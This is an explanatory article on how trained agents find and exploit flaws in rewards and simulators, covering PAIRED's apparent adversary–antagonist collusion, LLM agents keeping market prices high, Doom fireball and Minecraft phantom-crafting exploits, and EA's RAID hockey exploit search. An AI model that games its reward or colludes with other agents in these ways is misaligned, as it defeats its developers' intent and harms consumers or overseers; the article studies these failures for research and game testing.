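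*Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes another problem that the win rate between co-trained agents can hide. Two agents trained against each other, and the win rate between them stayed near 50 percent while one agent's win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5 percent to 21.6 percent over 4,000 matches. The agents had adapted so closely to each other that they played badly against other opponents. The paper recommends regular tests against a fixed outside opponent.

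A test against an outside opponent is good at catching a decline, but an exploit that works on everyone would raise the score. The developer would know that something had changed but would still have to watch matches to find out what.

### How a population spreads a discovery

Population-based training gives an exploit another way to spread, because weak agents copy stronger ones. If one of the 30 Quake agents discovers the speed boost, and every agent that has it gets copied once per 1,000 matches, the number of agents with the boost goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and then all 30. That takes 5,000 matches, or about 1 percent of the training. Real copying would be less regular, since an agent has to be clearly stronger before another copies it.

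This process would have favored the speed boost. Teammates changed from match to match, so an agent that pushed its partners would have helped every team it joined, while each partner benefited only in the matches they played together. The shooter's rating would therefore have risen most, and other agents would have been more likely to copy it.

Selection in this experiment depended on winning, which would have limited other exploits. An agent that farmed points without winning more matches would have earned a high reward but a poor rating, and would eventually have copied another agent. Had the experiment ranked agents by reward, the farming would have spread.

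Copying also erases whatever the weaker agent had learned, including any defense against the exploit. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse as a limitation of their method. Once every agent has the exploit, none gains an advantage from it, but an agent that gave it up would start losing.

### Why OpenAI Five subtracted the other team's reward

Two opposing teams can't both win a match, but they can both collect the smaller rewards that developers add to help training. In Dota, for instance, both teams could stay apart and gather gold. OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each agent's reward to keep agents from finding what it called "positive-sum situations", in which both teams gain.

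A simplified example shows how this works. Each team either gathers gold or attacks, and the points are invented.

| What the teams do | Points before subtraction | Points after subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both gather | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| One attacks while the other gathers | 8 for the attacker, 5 for the other | +3 and −3 |
| Both attack | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

Before subtraction, a team that breaks the truce drops from 10 points to 8, so both teams do best to leave each other alone. They can reach this truce without communicating, because each team learns that attacking earns it less. After subtraction, breaking the truce raises a team's reward from 0 to 3.

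OpenAI gave its reason in one sentence and reported no cases of agents cooperating across teams, so the subtraction may have been purely a precaution. It also doesn't remove many exploits, because if a trick helps whichever team uses it, both teams still have to use it to avoid falling behind, as with the constant attacks in Dota.

In hide-and-seek, whatever the hiders gained for staying hidden, the seekers lost, so both sides could not increase their rewards together. Under Quake's default points, a capture earns points for the scoring team and takes none from the other, so two teams that left their flags undefended could both earn more. DeepMind's main agents could learn to penalize opposing captures, and selection for winning favored agents that did.

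### Suspected collusion in PAIRED

Collusion is harder to prevent when the designers want some of the agents to cooperate. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a training method called PAIRED, in which one agent designs tasks for two others. The designer, called the adversary, has an ally, the antagonist. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers actually want to train. The adversary and the antagonist both earn

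regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

and the protagonist tries to make this number small.

Subtracting the protagonist's score from the antagonist's keeps the adversary from setting impossible tasks. If it builds a maze with no way out, both players score 0 and so does the adversary. If the antagonist can score 80 in a maze where the protagonist manages only 50, the adversary earns 30, and the protagonist has something it can learn. In the two hardest test mazes, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40 and 18 percent of trials, compared with 10 and 0 percent for agents trained by an adversary that only tried to lower their score.

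Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers also tried PAIRED on a simulated robot, with the adversary applying forces as the robot moved, but training failed. The adversary seemed to distinguish between the two agents. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, which increased the difference in their scores without teaching the protagonist anything useful.

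The researchers never established exactly how the adversary told the two agents apart. The agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current position revealed which one was in control. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions the adversary could recognize. Dharna and colleagues present both ideas as possibilities, although they title the account "PAIRED Agents Learned to Collude".

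Recognition is a plausible explanation because the two settings differ. The adversary finishes a maze before either agent enters it, and both agents play the same maze. On the robot, the adversary can respond to what each agent does, so the two may face different tasks. Suppose two equally skilled agents would each score 60 without interference. If the adversary holds the protagonist to 20 and leaves its rival at 60, the formula gives a regret of 40, although the protagonist has no skill to learn from its rival. An adversary that had to choose all its forces in advance and apply the same ones to both agents couldn't favor either.

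The 2020 paper reports that PAIRED succeeded in a similar setting, where the adversary twisted the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Agents trained with PAIRED coped better with changes in mass and friction than agents trained against the score-lowering adversary. Dharna and colleagues don't explain how the failed attempt relates to this experiment, so it would be wrong to conclude that PAIRED always fails when the adversary can act during play.

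Breaking up the alliance between the adversary and the antagonist can weaken training. Dennis and colleagues tested two versions in which the antagonist's role passed between agents, making it harder for the antagonist to coordinate with the adversary. In both versions, the agents learned to solve less complex mazes than with the original method. The method works better when the adversary has information about what its ally can do, but the adversary must not give that ally an easier task.

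Language models that train by setting problems for themselves have a related problem. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) trains one model in two roles, putting bugs into software and repairing them. In its theoretical analysis, the bug-maker has several strategies that always earn at least as much reward as the alternatives but can stop both roles from improving. The paper adopts some safeguards against these strategies.

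### Language models that keep prices high

Recent studies have looked for collusion among language-model agents mainly in simulated markets. Even without a software bug, the agents can profit together in a way that defeats the competition the market is meant to produce.

Agents sometimes cooperate explicitly. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents that could talk to one another agreed on a price of 15 and kept it through the tenth and final round. One of them proposed to "avoid any unnecessary competition". *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that instructions automatically tuned for profit made price coordination more stable, and that the coordination carried over to markets with different demand.

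The effect depends heavily on the number and kind of agents in the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents instructed to value future profit raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level. Three such agents raised them by 36 percent, four by 11 percent and five by 3 percent. When a language model faced a simpler learning program, the coordination broke down completely. A mixed group of agents may therefore offer some protection that self-play lacks, since self-play uses identical copies.

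High prices alone don't prove that agents are colluding. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that a cartel needs a threat, so that if one seller cuts its price, the others make the cut unprofitable. They test for this by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and comparing its rival's response with the rival's behavior in the unchanged market.

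They trained a small language model against different rivals and then paired each resulting agent with a copy of itself:

- Training against a copy of itself taught the model a fixed markup close to the competitive price. It ignored what its rival did.
- Training against a rival that copied its last price taught it to keep prices high. It didn't respond to price cuts, so a rival could have profited by undercutting it.
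- Training against a rival that cheated taught it to match price cuts. In four of nine training runs, this was enough to make large cuts unprofitable.

The second and third kinds of agent could earn the same cartel-level profits, but only the third could enforce them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* calls measuring outcomes "the only currently feasible diagnostic". Tran and Yu's experiment is good evidence against that, at least for simulated markets that researchers can copy and rerun. Their test is also a reason to be cautious about what agents write, since most of the language models that mentioned price wars never started one.

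## Why training finds the places where the simulator is wrong

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the angle that sends it through the wall. A player pressing buttons at random would almost never do this. The simulation lemma, a result in reinforcement learning theory, explains how a flaw that hardly affects a random player can still determine how a trained agent plays.

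### The gap between the simulator and the intended task

The simulator and the intended task can be treated as two versions of a game with the same states, actions and rewards. They differ only in their transitions, the probabilities of what happens after each action. For example, a ramp pressed into a corner sometimes ends up outside the field in the simulator, but never in the intended task. Nobody has code for the intended task, but comparing the two versions makes it possible to define exactly how much a flaw is worth.

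Let J<sub>sim</sub>(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns in the simulator, and J<sub>task</sub>(π) what the same policy would earn in the intended task. *Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) gives an exact formula for the difference between two such games. With visits counted in the simulator, it becomes

J<sub>sim</sub>(π) − J<sub>task</sub>(π) = γ × Σ N(s, a) × D(s, a)

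The symbols have these meanings:

- s is a state of the game and a is an action. Σ means adding up over every combination of the two.
- γ is the discount factor.
- N(s, a) is how often, on average, the policy takes action a in state s during a game in the simulator. Later visits count for less, by the same discount as later rewards.
- D(s, a) is the advantage the flaw gives at that point. It is the average value of the next state in the simulator minus the average value of the next state in the intended task. The value of a state is the reward that the policy would go on to collect from there in the intended task.

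Suppose hiders would earn 40 more points in the rest of the match if a ramp were gone, and a certain push sends the ramp through the wall half the time. D for that push is then half of 40, or 20. Where the simulator is right, D is zero and the term drops out.

To derive the formula, suppose a game starts in the simulator and switches to the intended task after some number of steps. Switching at the start gives J<sub>task</sub>, and never switching gives J<sub>sim</sub>. Moving the switch one step later changes only one transition, and the average effect of that change is D, discounted for the time that has passed. Adding up these effects gives the gap between J<sub>sim</sub> and J<sub>task</sub>.

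In a game with several agents, π can stand for all their policies together and a for all their actions. If the reward is also wrong, the gap has a second sum, in which N multiplies the difference between the two rewards.

Developers determine where the simulator is wrong, but training determines N. Training also changes D, because a stronger player can do more with a lucky position. An agent that lands on the far side of the map gains nothing if it then wanders at random. Similarly, a push from a teammate in Quake doesn't help a runner who doesn't know the way home.

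An older form of the lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, gives an upper limit on the gap. As *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) restates it for rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

2γ / (1 − γ)² × average transition error

The error at each step is the largest difference between the two games in the probability of any outcome, averaged over the states the policy visits in the simulator. With γ at 0.99, the multiplier is 19,800, but no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so an average error of just over half a percent is enough to make the limit useless. Measuring the error on another policy's play doesn't help, because that policy visits different states.

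### A bug that random play meets once in 100,000 steps

The bug in the crate-carrying game throws an agent across the map when two crates collide. Suppose a match lasts 1,000 steps and an agent moving at random triggers the bug once in 100,000 steps, or once in 100 matches. Each use adds 5 points to what the agent would otherwise score. Future rewards are not discounted, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

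| Policy | Uses of the bug per match | Score in the simulator | Score in the intended task | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random play | 0.01 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Careful delivery | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Delivery with the bug | 1 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Training selects the last policy because it scores 12, though it would be the worse of the two delivery policies in the game the designers intended. The bug now accounts for 5 points per match instead of 0.05, even though nobody has changed the code and the simulator still handles 99.9% of this policy's steps correctly.

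A developer who watched 20 matches of random play would have about an 18 percent chance of seeing the bug. In a million training matches, or a billion steps, even an agent that never improved would encounter it about 10,000 times. Learning makes these encounters more frequent, because when one earns a reward, the actions that led to it become a little more likely. Exploits that need several steps in the right order can still take very long to find, as box surfing did.

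If a bug lowered the agent's score by 5 points, training would push its use toward zero, and it would hardly affect the final score. Training therefore tends to remove the effects of errors that hurt the agent and multiply the effects of errors that help it.

The two delivery policies also fit a formal definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). Two sets of transitions are "exploitable" if some policy scores higher than another under one set and lower under the other. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. If policies may also change their behavior over time, the only exceptions are when both sets of transitions give the same ranking of all policies, or when one of them gives every policy the same score.

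The result guarantees that the simulator ranks some pair of policies wrongly, but this may not matter much in practice, because the difference in their scores may be tiny and training may never come near either of them. The paper also relaxes its definition to allow some error, and calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before the guarantee fails, using a sharper bound from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

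The boundary between bad environments and bad rewards is fuzzy. The paper also proves that for every pair of policies a faulty simulator ranks wrongly, there is a faulty reward that ranks them wrongly in a correct simulator. However, a faulty simulator can't always reproduce a wrong ranking caused by a faulty reward. For example, if the reward depends only on the agent's action and the policies ignore the state of the game, changing the transitions can't affect either policy's score.

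### Why the winning score is usually too high

Even if a simulator's errors favor no particular kind of play, choosing the policy with the best score favors policies that the errors happen to help. Suppose several policies would all score 100 in the intended task, and the simulator's errors independently raise or lower each score by 10 with equal probability. The expected error for any one policy is zero. But if a developer tests two policies and keeps the one with the higher score, there is a three in four chance that at least one gained 10 points, so the winner's score is too high by 5 on average. With ten policies, it is too high by almost 10 on average.

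Playing more matches in the same simulator doesn't correct a score inflated by a bug. Extra matches average out luck, but the bug is present in every match. Correcting the score requires testing the strategy in an environment with different errors, ideally the real game.

A winner with an inflated score can still be the right choice. If one of the ten policies had a true score of 130, it would win even if a simulator error lowered its score by 10 points. Selection does the most harm when the candidates' real abilities are close, because simulator errors then determine the ranking.

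### Doom inside a neural network

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, measured the gap directly by training agents in an imitation of a game and then having them play the original. The game was a level of the shooter *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of more than 750 over 100 games counts as solving the level.

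The imitation was a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what a game will do next. Ha and Schmidhuber built and used it as follows:

1. An agent that moved at random played 10,000 games, which the researchers recorded.
2. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers.
3. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the agent would die, from the current numbers and the agent's action.
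4. A very small controller, with 1,088 weights, trained to survive as long as possible in the second network's predictions. It never touched the real game.
5. The researchers then put the controller into the real game.

In early experiments, the agent learned to stop the monsters' attacks by the way it moved, which is impossible in *Doom*. In some games, its movements kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move in a way that extinguished the fireball.

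Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why this exploit was easy to find. First, the simulator had learned from random play, so its predictions were poor in situations that random play seldom reaches. It couldn't maintain the correct number of monsters in the room. Second, the controller received the predicting network's internal memory, which they compare to giving a player access to the internal states of the game engine.

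The researchers could make the simulator more or less random through a setting called temperature. The network gives probabilities for what might come next, and the simulator draws from them. At a low temperature it almost always picks the most likely continuation, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely ones more often. The table gives average survival in steps, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

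| Temperature | Learned simulator | Real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play, for comparison | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the agent survived almost the full time in the simulator and then did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because the simulator never switched to the less likely continuation in which a fireball appears. Nearly every policy would have had a perfect score, so the agent had nothing to learn. On their account, this result is not an extreme case of the fireball exploit. They report no separate score for the agent that put out fireballs by moving. The row for 1.00 is probably a better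 guide to what an agent can gain from a simulator that does produce fireballs. At that temperature, the agent survived about a third longer in the simulator than in *Doom*.

Randomness brought the fireballs back and made the simulator harder to manipulate, since a movement that prevents a fireball in one continuation may fail in another. With the randomness set to 1.15, the simulator was harder than *Doom* itself because fireballs moved erratically and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. The agent therefore did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the simulator became too hard to learn much from, though the agent played more consistently. Developers of hand-written simulators randomize the physics for similar reasons.

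The average of 1,092 steps is the best of five results, so it may be slightly too high. With 100 games per setting, its standard error is about 56 steps. Its lead of 224 steps over the agent trained at 1.00 is unlikely to be due to luck in those games.

This is a single-agent case, because the monsters were part of the simulator and didn't learn from the agent. If they had been learning opponents, the network would also have had to predict how they respond to styles of play that weren't in its recordings.

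### Learned simulators in 2025 and 2026

Learned simulators have become far more capable since then. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which trained inside a learned version of *Minecraft*, a game about gathering materials and building. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds there after learning only from recordings, without practicing in the actual game. Its simulator must have been accurate enough along the routes that led to diamonds, but it did not have to be accurate everywhere.

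Exploitation remains a problem. *World Models* (2026), a survey with the same main title as the *Doom* paper, calls it a central concern for training of this kind. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related fields, notes that the model's accuracy and data coverage still limit what agents can learn from imagined experience, and that testing such agents still requires real or held-out interaction.

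A bug in a hand-written simulator, such as one in a collision function, is usually confined to certain situations, and a programmer can correct the line responsible. A learned simulator is a neural network that makes small errors almost everywhere and larger ones where it had little data. Improving the policy can increase these errors, since a better policy reaches states the recordings don't cover. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a robot-training system that addresses this by feeding the updated policy's experience back into the simulator. This is needed, according to the survey, because a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. In the terms of the simulation lemma, N has changed, so the simulator needs to be accurate in different places.

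*HaWMPO* (2026), a method for robots, uses a separate model to score how far an imagined sequence has departed from reality. Training uses the score to limit how much bad sequences harm the policy.

People can also judge what a simulator gets wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing a person two imagined sequences and asking which is more physically realistic. In the paper's example, one agent reaches the end of a maze in seven steps, and another passes through a wall and reaches it in three. A person would choose the seven-step sequence as more realistic, but if asked which agent did better, they might choose the one that passed through the wall and so reinforce the exploit.

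Their method collects comparisons mostly from situations where several copies of the simulator make different predictions, a sign that the training data there was thin. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of transitions that the simulator predicted correctly from 87.6 percent to 97.2 percent, compared with 93.2 percent when the same number came from evenly sampled situations. In the largest mazes, 20 by 20, the advantage was smaller, at 94.9 percent against 93.2 percent.

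These results are promising but indirect. A program that knew the correct answers made the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people would do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the simulator's accuracy but didn't test whether an agent trained in it would still walk through walls. As the crate example shows, an agent may need only one remaining error to exploit.

### Whether knowledge of human play prevents exploits

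None of the agents in Quake, hide-and-seek or Dota learned from human play. Two experiments give some evidence that agents that do learn from it can still take absurd shortcuts, although in both the fault lay partly in how the software detected success.

OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) trained a network to imitate people playing *Minecraft*, using about 70,000 hours of online video. VPT then used reinforcement learning to teach the network to make a diamond pickaxe, with rewards for each item needed along the way. The network had to use the same mouse and keyboard controls as a person.

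Dharna and colleagues report that this agent learned to collect rewards for items it had never made. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item can appear in the inventory without being crafted. This uses up no materials, and the player can't use the item, but the reward function counted it as obtained. An agent that got a crafting table this way earned the point for it but couldn't use it to make a wooden pickaxe.

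Imitation probably helped the agent reach this glitch. An agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. An agent trained to imitate people already tends to open the inventory and choose recipes, which are also the first steps of phantom crafting.

More specific human knowledge seems to have helped. The researchers trained a copy of the network further on videos of the game's opening minutes, then applied the same reinforcement learning. According to Dharna and colleagues, this version didn't learn the glitch, and the researchers thought its stronger habit of crafting properly was the reason. It earned an average reward of 25, compared with about 13 for the general version, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of its games.

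It is unclear how much of that difference is due to the glitch. Dharna and colleagues say the researchers suspected that phantom crafting was the main reason the general version couldn't even get as far as a pickaxe. But the 2022 paper reports that this version learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, and that it failed because it was very unlikely to try the next step, smelting iron. An agent needs a real pickaxe to mine stone, so the published agent must have crafted some tools properly. The later account may describe an earlier training run.

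The other experiment, *Motif* (2023), trained an agent to play *NetHack*, a dungeon game from 1987, and drew on human knowledge through the language model Llama 2. The model compared pairs of messages from the game and picked the one that suggested better play. *Motif* turned these choices into a reward and combined it with the game's own. In the hardest task, the agent earned 50 points for reaching the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon.

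The agent succeeded in about 30 percent of games, almost always without leaving the first level. After surviving for thousands of turns, it met a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The software checked only the monster's appearance, so it marked the task complete.

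The human-derived reward did make the agent behave more like a human in other ways. Agents trained only on the game's score killed their own pet in 99.4 percent of games, because it brought points, compared with 33.4 percent for agents trained on the language model's judgments. But the agent also learned from those judgments to fight and stay alive, which the yellow mold trick requires. Agents with only the game's reward never discovered the trick or reached the Oracle legitimately.

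When the researchers reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without substantially changing their meaning, the agent avoided the exploit and learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. That is encouraging, but developers couldn't rely on a safeguard that depends on such a small difference in wording. The experiment is also a limited test of human knowledge, since Llama 2 judged only short messages and nobody asked it whether a hallucinated Oracle should count.

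### When real play pays more

Some exploits may disappear as agents improve. Dharna and colleagues argue that phantom crafting is one of them, because an agent that can use real tools loses later rewards by relying on fake ones. They infer this from how the game works and have no measurements of an agent giving up the glitch.

The published rewards support the argument. A crafting table earns 1 point whether it is real or not, so an agent that doesn't yet know what to do with a table does just as well with a phantom, which needs no wood. But a real table lets the agent earn another 16 points for the items from a wooden pickaxe to an iron one, not counting coal and torches. Once the agent can earn some of those points, the phantom is the worse choice. With SMAC's standard reward, shield farming is likewise worthwhile mainly for teams that can't yet win.

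Training leads agents to drop an exploit only if it gets in the way of something better. A hider that has pushed a ramp through the wall can still build a shelter, and a seeker that surfs on a box still has to find the hiders, so neither has to give up its exploit to get better at the rest of the game.

In *NetHack*, the agent couldn't score higher by finding the real Oracle, because a hallucinated one earned the same 50 points and ended the task. The researchers also trained the agent on a version in which success counted only if it wasn't hallucinating. It still reached the Oracle, though less often, so it could learn the intended route once the shortcut no longer worked.

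## NHL 26 and other games: training agents to look for exploits

This tendency is a nuisance when the aim is good play, but a developer can use it to find flaws by training an agent on an unfinished game and watching where it gains an advantage. Researchers at Electronic Arts (EA), a large game publisher, tried this first on small levels with planted flaws and later on the goalkeeper in a commercial hockey game.

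### A wall with a hole in it

Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) built four test levels in the style of a first-person shooter for *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which they had presented at a conference in August 2020. In a level called Exploit, one wall looked solid, but players could walk through it because it had no collision mesh, the invisible shape that an engine uses to stop a player. A similar level, Stuck Player, had five areas that a player could enter but not leave.

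The agents moved, turned and jumped using gamepad-like controls. They received reward for getting closer to a goal and lost the same amount for moving away from it. The researchers compared them with a scripted agent of the kind studios already use. It follows a navigation mesh, which is a map of walkable routes prepared in advance. The learning agents soon walked through the gap in the wall, but the scripted agent never did because its map didn't include that route.

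Heat maps, which show how often agents visit each part of a level, exposed the flaw. After 5 million training steps, the agents had spread fairly evenly over the level. By the end of training, they kept to a nearly ideal route to the goals, which went through the wall. A tester could spot the problem without knowing about the missing mesh, because the map showed agents frequently passing through the wall.

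For the other level, the researchers marked where each agent was when its time ran out, and the marks clustered in all five traps. Traps should be easiest to find early in training, while the agents still wander, because a fully trained agent has little reason to leave its best route. Useful shortcuts are easier to spot at the end of training.

The system produced about 30,000 actions a second, which Bergdahl and colleagues equate to 3,000 people playing at once. That comparison covers only the number of actions, and 3,000 people would try a much wider range of ideas. The levels were small, and the researchers had planted the flaws themselves. They recommend using learning agents alongside scripted tests, especially for single, well-separated tasks.

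### Twenty runs and two shots

In EA's hockey games, human playtesters look for shots that the AI-controlled goalie can't handle. They have to search again whenever the developers change the goalie or the game. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) automated part of this search on a development version of *EA Sports NHL 26*.

They trained one forward to score against the goalie, with no other players on the ice. The goalie doesn't learn, so its weaknesses stay the same throughout training, like those of the scripted enemies in StarCraft. The agent uses the same controller sticks and buttons as a person, but it can choose an action only every fifth frame, and the program smooths its stick movements. Without these limits, the agent might score through reactions that no customer could copy.

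The agent earns reward for scoring goals, moving the puck closer to the net, and taking shots that are promising by the game's own calculation. Training stops when the agent reaches a 90 percent chance of scoring or hasn't improved for 50,000 steps.

Fuchs and colleagues first ran this ordinary training 20 times, each with a different random start. The runs took 16 to 152 minutes. Nine agents settled on a snapshot, a quick shot with little windup, from the left of the goal, and the other 11 on a backhand from the right. If a third strategy had a 15 percent chance of appearing in each run, 20 runs would miss it only about 4 percent of the time, so more runs were unlikely to help much.

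The agents converged on two shots because training optimizes for the best strategy, not for a collection of good ones. Suppose one shot scores 90 percent of the time and another 70 percent. An agent that tries both gets more reward from the first, so training makes the first more common and the agent practices the second less. A new random start can change which shot the agent discovers first, but not which one scores more often. The agents converged even though the algorithm in these runs, Soft Actor-Critic, encourages them to vary their actions.

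A tester using this method would find exploits one or two at a time. Another run would probably find nothing new until the developers changed the goalie. If they decided that the backhand was good hockey and left it alone, later runs would keep finding it.

### Taking away the reward for known shots

The method that Fuchs and colleagues propose, RAID, avoids the wait by changing the reward instead of the goalie:

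1. Start a list of known strategies. It can be empty, or testers can enter shots they already know.
2. Train a new agent from scratch. It earns the usual reward, except that scoring in a way similar to anything on the list earns nothing.
3. When training ends, let the best version of the agent play until it has scored 100 goals.
4. Record the average position of those shots and the most common shot type.
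5. Add this strategy to the list, unless the agent's chance of scoring is below 10 percent.
6. Return to step 2.

The 10 percent rule excludes failed runs from the list. An agent with such a low score may have got stuck, and a later agent might use the same shot well.

A strategy counts as different if, compared with every entry on the list, it meets at least one of two conditions:

shot type ≠ listed shot type, or distance between shot positions > 2 meters

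If the list contains one backhand, another backhand taken 1.5 meters from the first one's location earns nothing, while one taken 2.5 meters from it earns the full reward. A snapshot from the same spot as the first backhand also earns the full reward. The rule concerns only the end of the attack, but it also affects how agents approach the shot. In the longer of two searches, the 12th and 13th agents shot from almost the same place but skated in from opposite sides, because one used a backhand and the other a snapshot.

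The NHL developers' feedback led to the 2-meter limit. A tester who wants fewer similar results can raise it to 4 meters without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. Some earlier methods train many agents together and reward each for being unlike the others, so what counts as different changes as they learn, which can make training unstable. In RAID, the list stays fixed while each agent trains, but the agents have to train one after another, which takes longer.

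### What the hockey agents found

Fuchs and colleagues ran one search with 10 agents, which took 14 hours on a single PC, and another with 30 agents, which took 48 hours. With their first 10 agents, both searches found the two shots from ordinary training and eight others. In the longer search, new strategies then became harder to find:

| Agents, in order of training | Number trained | Strategies added to the list |
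| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 to 19 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 to 30 | 11 | 3 |

That makes 19 strategies, or one for every two and a half hours of computing. The researchers stopped there because finding more good shots in a practical amount of time had become unlikely.

When Fuchs and colleagues showed the results of their first RAID run to the development team, six strategies matched exploits that playtesters had already found in manual sessions lasting hours. The exploits were still available because the experiment used an outdated version of the game. The matches are good evidence that RAID finds flaws that matter to a studio, but we can't calculate a detection rate from them because the paper doesn't report how many exploits the playtesters had found in total. It also doesn't report how many of the remaining strategies the team considered acceptable. Fuchs and colleagues keep the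 six matching strategies secret so that players can't use them.

Some agents surprised the researchers by scoring without taking a shot. The program recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so it did not record these goals, and later agents could earn reward for them again. The researchers changed the program to use the puck's last position before the goal in such cases.

Averaging the shot positions also works poorly when an agent scores from more than one place. One agent in the shorter search shot from either of two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its 100 goals came from more than 2 meters from the average position, so they still counted as new. If an agent used two spots 5 meters apart equally often, the average would lie 2.5 meters from each, and the rule would exclude neither. Fuchs and colleagues suggest clustering nearby shots, which would let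 the list hold both spots.

### What people still have to decide

A shot that nearly always scores may be good design. Players expect practice to improve their results, and they would be frustrated if no move worked reliably. RAID measures how often a strategy scores, but a person has to judge whether it should score that often. A developer might keep a shot that takes a difficult feint to set up and remove one that works because the goalie turns the wrong way. The developer can then add the approved shot to the list so that later searches ignore it.

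Playtesters also have to confirm repairs by trying the shot themselves. The two searches found mostly similar strategies, but each missed at least one that the other found, so a new search may fail to find an exploit that still works after a change to the goalie. Rerunning the old agent isn't reliable either, because even a slight change in the goalie's behavior can make the agent fail while a person could still use the trick.

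People also choose what counts as a "different" strategy, and that choice is easier for a lone forward than for a team. Fuchs and colleagues leave games with several players to future work. In capture the flag, a rule based only on the carrier's route would treat an ordinary run and one sped up by a teammate's shots as the same strategy. To separate them, the rule would have to include what teammates do to each other.

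### Testers that look for new places

Another way to get variety is to reward exploration. Fuchs and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Gordillo and other EA researchers that gave agents larger rewards for visiting parts of a map they had rarely seen. In a simple version, the nth visit to a place earns 1/√n, so the first visit earns 1 point and the hundredth earns 0.1. Such curiosity-driven agents are suited to finding holes and traps far from any useful route. They are less suited to finding exploits that take practice, because the bonus for new places draws them away from a trick before they master it. Fuchs and colleagues wanted shots that scored often, so they chose a different approach.

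Conversely, an agent that only explores may never reach a bug that lies behind a difficult task. *Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019), an early tester for online combat games, addresses this by rewarding both winning and exploring. Three of the researchers worked at a laboratory of the Chinese game company NetEase, according to the conference program.

Wuji combines reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm, which selects and varies agents much as population-based training does. It also uses multi-objective optimization, which compares agents on several measures without reducing them to one score. For example, if one agent completes 90 percent of its tasks and visits 50 different situations, and another completes 60 percent and visits 200, both are worth keeping because each is better on one measure. A third agent that completes 50 percent and visits 100 is not worth keeping,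 because the second beats it on both measures.

A testing program has to recognize a bug as well as reach it. Zheng and colleagues studied 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and proposed four oracles, automatic checks for whether something has gone wrong. Wuji then found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, which the developers confirmed. A crash is easy to check for, but many flaws leave the game running. *GLIB*, a tool for detecting graphical glitches, was built to address this problem. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), NetEase's bug reports contained many such glitches, and tests that looked only for crashes missed them.

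### Language models that play and report

Language models have some knowledge of how games normally work, so they can report a fault even if it doesn't help them score. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TITAN, a tester for large online role-playing games. TITAN turns the game's data into short descriptions such as "low health", suggests about five sensible actions and lets a language model choose. After 20 actions without progress, it asks the model what has gone wrong and whether a bug could be the cause.

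On 20 tasks from two commercial games, TITAN found 82 percent of the known bugs, compared with about 45 percent for Wuji and 18 percent for professional testers. TITAN's false alarm rate was 30 percent. The detection rates need some caution because they match nine, five and two bugs out of 11, which would be the results for the first game alone. For the second game, the paper gives two conflicting counts for Wuji, four bugs and two. Wuji also had at most 60 minutes to learn each task. The human testers finished every task but were new to both games and tended to follow the expected route.

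TITAN also found four previously unknown bugs. One let a character pass through walls and floors because a missing file kept the collision data from loading, much like the flaw EA had planted in its test level. Another marked a task to defeat six enemies as complete after five. Both could help a player, and TITAN found them by departing from the usual way of doing the task.

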